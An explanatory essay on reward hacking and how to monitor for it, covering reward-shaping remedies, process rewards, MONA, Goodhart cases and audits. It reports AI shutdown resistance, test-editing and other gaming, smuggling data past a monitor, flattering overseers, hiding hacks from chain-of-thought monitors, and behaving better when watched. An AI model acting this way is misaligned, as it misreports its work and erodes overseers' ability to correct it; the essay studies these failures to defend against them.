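Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the written reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in one such environment. The interpretability team concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the team stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority over the task, the model no longer resisted shutdown.

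Critics doubted that the original instructions were ambiguous enough to explain the behaviour, since someone taking a maths quiz who has agreed to give up their pen if asked wouldn't normally hide it. In the comments on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, one reader proposed that the model recognises that avoiding shutdown helps with many goals, but that this reason isn't strong enough to override an explicit instruction. Someone replied by distinguishing narrow from general instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because it would stop the specific task the model is doing. In the general kind, training has made the model try to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. The person replying argued that the narrow kind, together with instruction following, was enough to explain the results.

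Ambiguity and instrumental reasoning can also both contribute to resistance. A model may misread which instruction takes priority and then stay on because that helps it do what it thinks it should. Staying on is still a subgoal, but it serves a mistaken goal. The clarified prompt corrects that goal, so resistance stopping doesn't rule out instrumental reasoning. It does count against a strong general drive to survive, at least in this model and setting, because such a drive should have kept the model resisting after the clarification.

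A more direct test would make staying on useless for the task without changing the instructions about shutdown. The experimenter could begin the shutdown after the model has finished, or tell the model that another system will complete the task. A model that resisted only so it could finish the task should then allow the shutdown. If it still resisted, that would be evidence that staying on was a goal in itself or that the model was acting out of habit.

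## Which reward designs fix which failure

A designer has to stop the agent from collecting the reward repeatedly if it is for a subgoal, and from getting a good reading without achieving the result if it is for a measurement. A complete solution to one of these problems may not help at all with the other.

### Paying for changes instead of places

In potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), its potential. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it gets an extra payment on top of the true reward:

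F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. When γ is 1, the payment is the change in the score. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that payments of this form never change which policy is best.

The proof adds up the payments. An agent that passes through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on collects

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

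Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to 0 as T grows, so shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to the total of every policy. If the agent maximises its average reward per step, with γ = 1, the shaping rewards add up to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). This amount can't keep growing, so its average per step approaches 0 as T grows.

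In the three-state example, with M = 20 and ε = 0.01, suppose the common state has a potential of 0, the middle state 10 and the final state 20. Shaping then adds 10 to the reward for entering the middle state and another 10 for moving on to the final state, but subtracts 20 for returning from there to the common state. It adds nothing when the agent stays where it is. The intended policy still averages 0.19 per step, and an agent that stays in the middle state still loses 1 per step. A flat reward of 0.2 for each step in the middle state was enough to keep the agent there permanently. The shaping reward for entering that state is fifty times as large but does no harm, because the agent has to lose it before it can earn it again.

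Discounting doesn't change this. With γ = 0.99, the agent gains 9.9 for entering the middle state and loses 0.1 for each further step there. If it stays forever, those losses, discounted to the moment it arrives, add up to exactly 9.9.

Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in earlier shaping schemes to rewards that lacked this form, and showed how to build potentials from distances and subgoals. For a coding agent, the potential could be 1 whenever it has a test that reproduces the bug and 0 otherwise. The agent would get 1 for the first such test and nothing for the second, and it would lose 1 if it deleted both.

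*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other kind of added reward may lead to a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. A designer who does know more can safely use some of these rewards, such as any flat reward below 0.198 in the middle state of the three-state example.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner makes the same updates if the designer leaves out the shaping rewards and uses the potentials to set its initial value estimates. Potential-based shaping is thus a first guess about value, which the agent's experience can correct. A flat reward for a promising state makes the same guess a permanent part of the goal.

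If an episode stops after T steps, the agent's return still includes γᵀΦ(s_T), so every final state should have the same potential, usually 0. Otherwise, an agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* that gets shaping rewards for height has an incentive to be at the top of the ladder when time runs out.

### Learning reward and value from the same choices

Shaping assumes that the designer already has the true reward and wants to add hints to it. It doesn't help when the hints are already mixed into a reward function that a system learned from people's choices. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the learner the model of choice described earlier, in which a person scores a clip as

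r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_T₋₁) + V(s_T)

The learner fits both r and V to the data, so the person's expectations about what comes next go into V, and the designer trains the agent on r alone. (Marklund and Van Roy also let r depend on the action.)

Two clips from the three-state example show how choices can separate r from V. In the first, the agent starts in the middle state, waits there for a step and then moves to the final state. In the second, it starts in the common state and goes through the middle state to the final one. Both clips last two steps and end in the same state, so V cancels. The total reward is −2 in the first clip and −1 in the second, so the person will tend to choose the second. From many such choices, the learner can work out that a step in the middle state is worth 1 less than a step in the common state, which it can't learn from the one-step clips considered earlier.

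V stands for what the person believes will follow, and that belief may be false. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One understood the grid. The other thought a robot leaving one side would reappear on the opposite side, and so placed a high value on the other corners. Their choices differed, but the method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed roughly 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the clips were short and never ended in the same square, and it learned faster from clips that did end in the same square.

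A learner that interprets choices as judgements of advantage can go wrong when people have false beliefs about the environment. If someone prefers a move to the left because they think the grid wraps around, an agent that knows it doesn't will infer that there is something good on the left. Marklund and Van Roy's method also works for people who ignore the future, since the value function V can be 0 everywhere. But when people judge clips by advantage, the method works only if their beliefs about the environment are correct.

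An error of 0.1 may still be too large. Rewards in the three-state example run from −1 to 20, so an error of 0.1 on the rescaled range equals 2.1 units. The agent stalls if the learned reward for the middle state is 1.2 units too high. The comparison is rough, because the grid is a different environment and 0.1 is an average over its squares. But it supports Marklund and colleagues' warning that perfect separation may be too difficult. The simulated people also followed the assumed model of choice exactly, which real people may not.

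### Crediting steps in a chain of reasoning

When a language model solves a maths problem in many steps, a reward for the final answer gives it little information about which steps helped. A process reward model scores each step, which again risks rewarding subgoals.

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) reward each step by how much it changes the chance of success. A separate model, the prover, tries to finish the solution from just before the step and from just after it. The step's reward is the success rate after it minus the rate before it. If the prover succeeds 60% of the time before a step and 80% after it, the reward is 0.2. Restating the question leaves the rate at 60%, so the reward is zero.

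When Setlur and colleagues rewarded the success rate itself, the model earned reward for restating the question and learned to begin its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". Training repeatedly got stuck on solutions like this, even though correct answers would have earned a higher reward.

The prover can't be too strong or too weak. A very strong prover can solve the problem from any step and a very weak one can't solve it from any, so with either one, no step seems to matter. Using the model as its own prover gives the same training signal as rewarding final answers alone. In experiments with Google's Gemma models, a 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for training both a 2-billion-parameter model and a 9-billion-parameter one. Rewarding progress raised the smaller model's accuracy by 11% and the larger one's by 15%. Both gains were more than 7% above what training on final answers achieved,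 and training needed about a sixth as many samples.

The prover's success rate acts as a potential, but the shaping guarantee doesn't fully carry over. If the agent maximised the sum of the progress rewards, that sum would reduce to the final result minus the prover's starting success rate. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step with its progress plus the model's chance of eventually succeeding. This speeds up learning, but it can reinforce the wrong steps when the steps that help the prover differ greatly from those that help the model.

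*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) scores a whole chain by its weakest step. Suppose a solution has three planning steps that score 0.9 each and a calculation that scores 0.4. The sum is 3.1, and another 0.9 planning step would raise it to 4.0. The lowest score stays at 0.4 however many such steps the model adds.

When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on the sum of the scores for its reasoning steps, it learned to think about problems without solving them. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model averaged about 30 on five maths benchmarks, down from 39.5 before training. When trained on the score of its weakest reasoning step instead, it reached 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 it got from training on checked final answers, and it learned about three times as fast.

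The weakest-step rule delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. At around step 270, the model began to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Replies without a solution have no weak step, and the process reward model scored them highly because it worked without information about whether a solution would follow. This is a faulty measurement, so combining the scores differently can't fix it. Checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3. But in another run, with the process rewards doubled, the answer checker accepted some long, repetitive answers, and training collapsed within five steps.

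### Approval from someone who looks ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, limit how far ahead the agent plans. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Instead of the total of present and future rewards, a MONA agent maximises only

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer gives it without seeing what the action leads to.

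A MONA agent ignores later rewards, so it is safe to reward it for reaching states of high value, at least if the overseer judges well. Suppose approval in the three-state example equals the value of the state that an action leads to. In the middle state, moving on earns 19.81 in approval and staying earns 18.63, so the MONA agent moves on. An ordinary agent with the same rewards stays, because it can collect 18.63 again at every step.

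Farquhar and colleagues also tested MONA on faulty measurements. In one environment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, such as tests that all expected the same output. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that it hadn't seen. The MONA model scored lower on the measured reward and much better on the hidden tests. MONA also prevented failures in two other environments, where ordinary training taught a model to smuggle an applicant's nationality past a monitor in a loan decision and taught a simple agent to block a camera so that it could score twice.

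Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence rewards at later steps, so it would have no reason to block a camera now to get more reward later. It still has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, for example by flattering the overseer. In the version of the three-state example with a faulty sensor, tampering gives a reward of 20 on the same step, so a MONA agent that gets the sensor reading as its immediate reward could still tamper.

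The overseer also has to give approval before seeing the outcome. If they wait to see how things turn out, plans that exploit the measurement over several steps can earn reward again. But an overseer judging in advance won't approve of a good move they can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players until after the game. Farquhar and colleagues presented MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and didn't recommend it for those of early 2025.

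### When an intermediate is a safe target

The general rule in *Constructing Goodhart* is that an intermediate quantity is safe to reward if every causal path from the available actions to the goal runs through it. The number of nails fails this test in the nail factory described earlier, because the factory also chooses the size of the nails, which affects the goal by a path that doesn't run through their number.

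For example, suppose the factory has a tonne of steel. It can make 100,000 nails of 10 grams, worth 2 cents each, for a total of $2,000. Or it can make a million nails of 1 gram that nobody can use. A manager who gets a bonus for each nail will choose the small ones.

Such trade-offs are common because well-run factories have already made the improvements that don't require them, so making more nails means giving up some size or strength. Pushing for more nails may still help at first if the factory was making too few.

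If one quantity leaves a path open, the designer can add others until the set covers every path. In the nail factory, number, size and strength are enough. A designer who knows exactly how these combine can reward the combination, which is as good as rewarding the value itself, apart from noise. If the weights are wrong, the manager will again sacrifice one quantity for another. Reward models that score several aspects of an answer separately use a similar idea, and Wang and colleagues list them among current remedies.

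The rule assumes that more of the intermediate means more of the goal, which isn't always true. Every route to the final state passes through the middle state, but spending longer there doesn't help. A designer could safely reward the number of times the agent passes through the middle state, but not the time it spends there.

The rule also applies only to causes of the goal, and a measurement usually doesn't cause the goal. A measurement instead needs the arrangement described earlier, in which actions can change the reading only by changing the goal.

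### Reward models that ignore length

In the earlier example of padded answers, length and quality went together only because both depended on how informative an answer was. Suppose a reward model can see an answer's length L and its number of facts C, which is an equally noisy sign of how informative it is. The best estimate of quality is then

(L + C)/3

Padding an answer by 2 units raises this score by 0.67 without improving the answer. A reward model that ignores length would use C/2, so padding would not raise the score. Its scores would correlate less well with quality on ordinary answers (0.50 instead of 0.58), but it would still be the better reward, at least until the language model learns to add pointless facts.

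Wang and colleagues' 2026 survey describes several ways to build such reward models. One limits how much information can pass through the reward model, to try to filter out irrelevant information. Length may still get through because it helps predict people's choices. Another method, CausalRM, divides the model's internal representation into a part for what people really care about and a part for things like verbosity, and uses adversarial training to keep them separate. For a common shortcut such as length, the survey finds that estimating the bias directly and correcting for it often works better than general robustness training.

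### Why this takes causal knowledge

All these methods depend on someone knowing which features matter, and data about past behaviour may not show which ones do. Suppose two companies have identical records, in which projects with many unit tests have few bugs. At Northern Software, writing tests uncovers bugs. At Southern Software, careful programmers write better code and also happen to write more tests. A reward for writing tests would improve the code at Northern and produce useless tests at Southern, but nobody could tell from the records alone which company should offer it.

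John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt proved more generally in 2020 that any procedure for designing scoring rules that encourage improvement must also solve a causal inference problem. By improvement they meant that people respond to a rule by changing the thing it is meant to assess, rather than gaming it by changing only the score. More records of the same sort won't help, but an experiment can. Each company could ask some randomly chosen programmers to write more tests and then count the bugs.

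### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

Some remedies, such as stopping training early, work without anyone knowing what kind of proxy is involved. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed another. The correlation in their definition of a proxy becomes less informative as the agent moves away from the ordinary policy.

To see how much less, measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the ordinary policy, and let ρ be their correlation. Then

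proxy = ρ × true reward + √(1 − ρ²) × remainder

where the remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward. An agent can raise the proxy through the remainder alone, but only by changing what it does and where it goes. Let D be the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much the frequencies of states and actions have changed. The remainder can contribute at most √(1 − ρ²) × D, so

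true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) × D)/ρ

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by 1. If D is 1.5, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.125. If D is 2, it could have fallen by 0.25.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore reduce the proxy reward by a penalty based on this divergence. The usual penalty in language-model training compares the probabilities of individual actions, whereas theirs compares how often the agent ends up in each situation. They found that their penalty was better at preventing reward hacking.

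The three-state example shows why correlation isn't enough. If the ordinary policy is the intended one, the proxy that gives a reward of 0.2 in the middle state has a correlation of 0.998 with the true reward. Staying in the middle state raises this proxy by only 0.001 standard deviations. But the agent goes from spending one step in 102 there to spending every step there, which makes D about 10. By the formula, the true reward can fall by up to 1.19 per step, and it falls by almost exactly that much. Even a tiny penalty on D would prevent this drop.

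The penalty also works against the faulty sensor. If the ordinary policy never tampers with it, D is infinite for any policy that does. But D is also infinite for any policy that takes a good action the ordinary policy never takes, so the penalty is most useful when ordinary behaviour is already acceptable.

### Two remedies for the wrong problem

Adding shaping to the reward from the faulty sensor doesn't prevent tampering, because shaping preserves the best policy under the reward it is added to, and that policy is to tamper. An agent that tampers stays in the common state, where shaping adds nothing, and still earns 20 per step. The intended policy still averages 0.196, because its shaping rewards cancel over each cycle.

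A perfect sensor would not fix the agent on the ladder, because it would only make the agent receive the misplaced reward more reliably. The sensor would correctly detect that the agent is on the top rung, and the agent would still get its reward for being there. In the three-state example, a perfect reading of the middle state would likewise leave the agent with 0.2 per step for staying and 0.198 for moving on.

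The table shows what each remedy does about these two failures, and about a reward that leaves out part of the goal:

| Remedy | Agent keeps collecting reward for a subgoal | Agent fakes a measurement | Reward omits a component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | Prevents it | No effect | No effect |
| Learning reward and value separately | Prevents it if the estimates are accurate enough | No effect | No effect |
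| Paying for progress | Removes the reward for idle steps | No effect if the final check is faulty | No effect |
| Scoring by the weakest step | Removes the reward for repetition | Delays it; some checked answers help | No effect |
| MONA | Prevents it if the overseer favours moving on | Prevents tampering that pays off only later | Helps if the overseer notices the omission |
| Rewarding a full set of intermediates | Can still stall if the reward is for time spent | No effect | Prevents it if the weights are right |
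| Ignoring a spurious attribute | No effect | Stops padding with that attribute | No effect |
| Locking sensors and test files | No effect | Closes the routes it covers | No effect |
| Penalty for leaving ordinary behaviour | Limits it | Limits it | Limits the damage |

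## What to monitor for each failure

The proxy reward rises whichever failure occurs, so a designer can't use it to choose a remedy. The logs should also record whether the agent goes on to finish the task if the designer rewards a subgoal, and whether the readings are still correct if the designer rewards a measurement.

### Signs that an agent is collecting a subgoal

In the three-state example, an agent that stays in the middle state for 1,020 steps collects 204 in proxy reward, at 0.2 per step. The intended policy collects about 202 in the same time, but it completes the task about ten times, while the stalled agent never does. In a run twice as long, both totals double, and the stalled agent still has no completions. A good first sign of a rewarded subgoal is therefore proxy reward that grows with the length of an episode while the number of completions does not.

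The count of completions must not depend on the reward signal. Otherwise, an agent that sets off the faulty sensor would appear to complete the task at every step.

To find out which subgoal is responsible, the designer can log how often the agent enters each state that earns reward and how long it stays there. The log would show many short approaches to the goal for the circling bicycle, and one very long visit to the top rung for the agent on the ladder. Counting visits alone would not reveal the ladder agent's problem.

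Some repetition of a subgoal is necessary, so the designer also has to know how much the task can use. This is easy with keys and chests, since any keys beyond the number of chests are surplus. It is harder with a coding agent, which may need several reproduction tests for a bug with several causes. The designer can get a rough standard from an agent rewarded only for finished repairs. If that agent writes 1.2 tests per bug and the suspect agent writes 4 on the same bugs, the suspect agent is probably writing most of the extra tests for the reward.

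Time to completion is useful but easy to misread. Suppose an early version of an agent finishes ten tasks in 50 minutes each, and a later version finishes four of them in 30 minutes each but reaches a two-hour limit on each of the other six. The average over finished tasks falls from 50 minutes to 30, even though the agent now finishes fewer tasks. The median over all ten rises from 50 minutes to the two-hour limit, so it describes the change much better.

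These signals can all be monitored without judging individual steps, which matters because each step may look right. In Marklund and colleagues' hypothetical case of an AI therapist, every one-minute exercise could be good therapy. The warning signs would be exercises that never get longer and patients who never finish treatment.

### Checking one measurement against another

An agent that edits a test file can finish quickly without repeating anything, so all the signals above may look normal. The designer therefore needs a second measurement of the same goal. For language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mentions held-out evaluations and human judgement, either of which can reveal over-optimisation. It adds that too much training can make a model verbose, sycophantic or rigid even when no reward hacking is measurable, so someone should also read the outputs.

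The second measurement helps most if its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose two sets of tests each pass 10% of bad patches. If their errors are independent, only 1% of bad patches pass both. If the same programmer wrote both sets and misunderstood the bug, the figure could be as high as 10%, in which case the second set would add nothing. A commenter on *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* argues for overlapping proxies because they give people more chances to notice a problem. Overlapping proxies can still have independent errors, since two measurements can cover the same goal and go wrong for different reasons.

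*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* suggests combining several metrics into one that is harder to game. This may well produce a better reward, but it gives the agent an incentive to game every metric in the combination. At least one metric should stay out of the reward so that the reward can be compared with it.

The designer should also audit the goal itself by having someone check whether a random sample of bugs is really fixed. The sample has to come from everything the agent did. In the customer-service setting described earlier, a model left out the rating link for hostile customers. An auditor would have to sample from all conversations to find the missing links, because nothing would look wrong with the ratings that did come in.

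Detecting rare failures requires large audits. If an agent cheats on 10% of tasks, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one case. If it cheats on 1%, the same chance requires a sample of about 300. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, so an audit that was large enough for their predecessors may be too small for them.

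### Why overall correlation is a weak check

Pan and colleagues found reward hacking even when the proxy had a strong positive correlation with the goal, so the correlation that designers often cite to defend a proxy doesn't rule out hacking. An invented example shows one way this can happen. Ninety-nine patches leave the tests alone and score from 1 to 99, and each is worth its score. The hundredth edits the tests, scores 100 and is worth 0. The correlation between score and worth is 0.94, but the ten highest-scoring patches are worth 85.5 on average, the top two 49.5, and the top one nothing. Training reinforces what scores highest, so the patch that edits the tests may have the most influence on what the agent learns, even though it hardly affects the correlation.

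*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* estimates how closely a measure must correlate with the true goal for selection to be safe when large errors are fairly common. With a correlation of 0.9, choosing fewer than about the top half can be counterproductive. With 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and choosing the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The paper also simulates a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how much past recommendations change a user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. The best version had a satisfaction score of 56,539, but the version that did best on the measure had a satisfaction score of only 986.

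A better check is to look at what happens to the goal as selection on the measure becomes stricter. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* defines four outcomes:

| Case | Among outputs with higher and higher scores |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The measure stays correlated with the goal, and the goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation falls to 0, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
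| Weak | The average of the goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The average of the goal falls towards its minimum |

In the earlier example of length and quality, choosing long answers is a benign case as long as nobody pads them. Among the longest 1%, the correlation drops from 0.5 to about 0.18, because those answers are similar in length and most of the remaining variation is noise. But their average quality is about 1.9, compared with 0 for all answers. A designer looking only at the correlation among top scores would reject a measure that was still working, which is why the paper calls correlation "only a first check" and then examines the expected goal.

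The strong case can occur when the worst outputs have the largest errors. In the paper's example, the goal averages 1 overall, and the error tends to be larger where the goal is smaller. With one choice of parameters, outputs that score above 100 have an average goal of about 0.0001. The patch that edits the tests is the same kind of case, since it has the largest error and repairs nothing.

"Weak" covers a wide range. If a coding agent's success rate fell from 60% to 30% and stayed there, the case would count as weak because the rate hadn't gone to 0. The 2024 paper also defines the terms differently, calling a case weak if the correlation among top scores is near 0 and strong if it is negative. Anyone reporting a "weak" effect should therefore say what happened to the goal.

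Spread can matter as much as averages. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) studies this in best-of-n sampling. Suppose that right answers have scores with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and wrong answers have mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂, all normally distributed. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, picking the best of n helps at first and later does harm. The top wrong answer catches up with the top right one at roughly

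n = exp((μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²))

Suppose the scores of right answers have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of wrong answers have mean 0. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, a right answer outscores a wrong one 73% of the time, and the crossover comes at about 3,000 answers. If it is 1.5, a right answer still outscores a wrong one 71% of the time, but the crossover comes at about 7 answers. The formula is approximate, and rough for so few answers, but a check on typical answers would clearly miss the difference.

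*Chasing the Tail* (2025) likewise finds that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among high-reward outputs. So besides the random audit, a designer should audit the top 10%, 1% and 0.1% of outputs by proxy score and compare the averages. The designer should repeat this audit during training, because outputs that are rare now may become typical later. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* advises checking externally before optimising further, especially in unfamiliar territory.

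### Two runs with the same score

The following logs are invented. A designer trains two copies of the coding agent with the same reward, which is 1 point for each reproduction test and 4 points for each bug whose project tests pass at the end. In both runs, the score per 100 bugs rises from 300 to 500.

| Log entry, per 100 bugs | Both runs at the start | Run A at the end | Run B at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
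| Proxy score | 300 | 500 | 500 |
| Reproduction tests written | 100 | 440 | 100 |
| Attempts that reach the time limit | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| Bugs whose project tests pass | 50 | 15 | 100 |
| Bugs that also pass locked tests | 48 | 14 | 22 |
| Difference between the last two entries | 2 | 1 | 78 |

The locked tests are a separate set that the agent can't see or change, and passing them earns no reward. They show that both runs have got worse, with fixes falling from 48 to 14 in one and from 48 to 22 in the other, but they don't show why on their own.

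The difference between passes on the project's tests and passes on the locked tests distinguishes the runs. In run A it is 1, so the project's tests are still a good guide to which bugs the agent has fixed. The agent is stalling, and the 440 reproduction tests show where. In run B the difference is 78, so most of the passes are false, and the designer should look at what the agent did to the tests.

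Counting edits to test files would separate the runs less reliably. Some correct repairs require changes to old tests, and an agent can cheat without editing any by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. The locked tests should use different inputs from the project's own so that such code fails them.

### A monitor is another measurement

The locked tests are useful only while the agent has no reason to game them. If the designer adds them to the reward, run B's agent gains by gaming them too, and the difference of 78 could shrink without the agent fixing any more bugs.

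OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, can catch far more reward hacking than one that sees only actions and outputs. It also reports that adding the monitor to the training reward can improve a model when optimisation is light.

Google got a less encouraging result when training put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, in a small run that wasn't part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but the share of reward hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

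Over the same run, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. If the number of hacks rose in proportion, silent hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4/11.2 ≈ 4.1). A monitor that counted hacking-related words would have shown a large improvement while hacking increased by about a quarter. In a comparable run where training put no pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the drop in mentions.

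Training can also accidentally put pressure on a model's reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* says that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to training pressure in around 8% of episodes. Developers should therefore log the inputs to each part of the reward, as well as the model's behavior.

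Even when a monitor is not part of the reward, discarding the runs it flags can select for agents that evade it. Suppose that 95 of every 100 training runs produce an agent that hacks the reward, and that the monitor catches nine-tenths of these and never flags an honest agent. If the developer discards every flagged run, about 9.5 hacking agents and 5 honest ones remain, so nearly two-thirds of the agents that pass are hackers. It is safer to respond to a flag by repairing the reward than by training again with the same one.

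Even without such pressure, a monitor that works on one task may fail on another. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compare an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one, so guessing would score 50%. One detector scored 88.9% on a traffic task and 45.2% on the COVID task. Every detector in their main comparison scored below 60% on at least one task.

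### What a request for wider access reveals

Suppose the logs include a coding agent's attempt to get administrator rights. The attempt shows that the agent can find a way to seek them, and suggests that it expects them to help with something. It is weak evidence of what they would help with, because wider access would be useful for many final goals, as the argument for instrumental convergence predicts.

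A request for administrator rights is stronger evidence of an objectionable goal when the task gives the agent no reason to ask for them. Suppose that 1% of agents have a final goal their developers would object to, and that 90% of those would ask for administrator rights whenever they could. If the task requires those rights, perhaps 60% of the other agents would ask too, and a request raises the probability of an objectionable goal only from 1% to about 1.5%. If the task doesn't require them and only 3% of the other agents would ask, a request raises the probability to about 23%. The log should therefore record both what the agent asked for and what the task needed.

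Even an unnecessary request doesn't show whether the agent wants access for its own sake. The agent may have misjudged the task, or it may be following a habit learned in training, where wider access usually helped. The usefulness-removal test can help distinguish access sought as a means from access sought as an end or out of habit. How the agent uses the access is probably better evidence of its goal than the request.

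A clean log is also ambiguous if the agent knows it is being monitored. *Why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended partly on what it believed about oversight and the grader's abilities. This is evidence that the gaming wasn't a simple habit, since a habit wouldn't change with such beliefs. A model like this could also behave better in monitored sessions than elsewhere, so testers should vary what they tell it about monitoring and compare the results.
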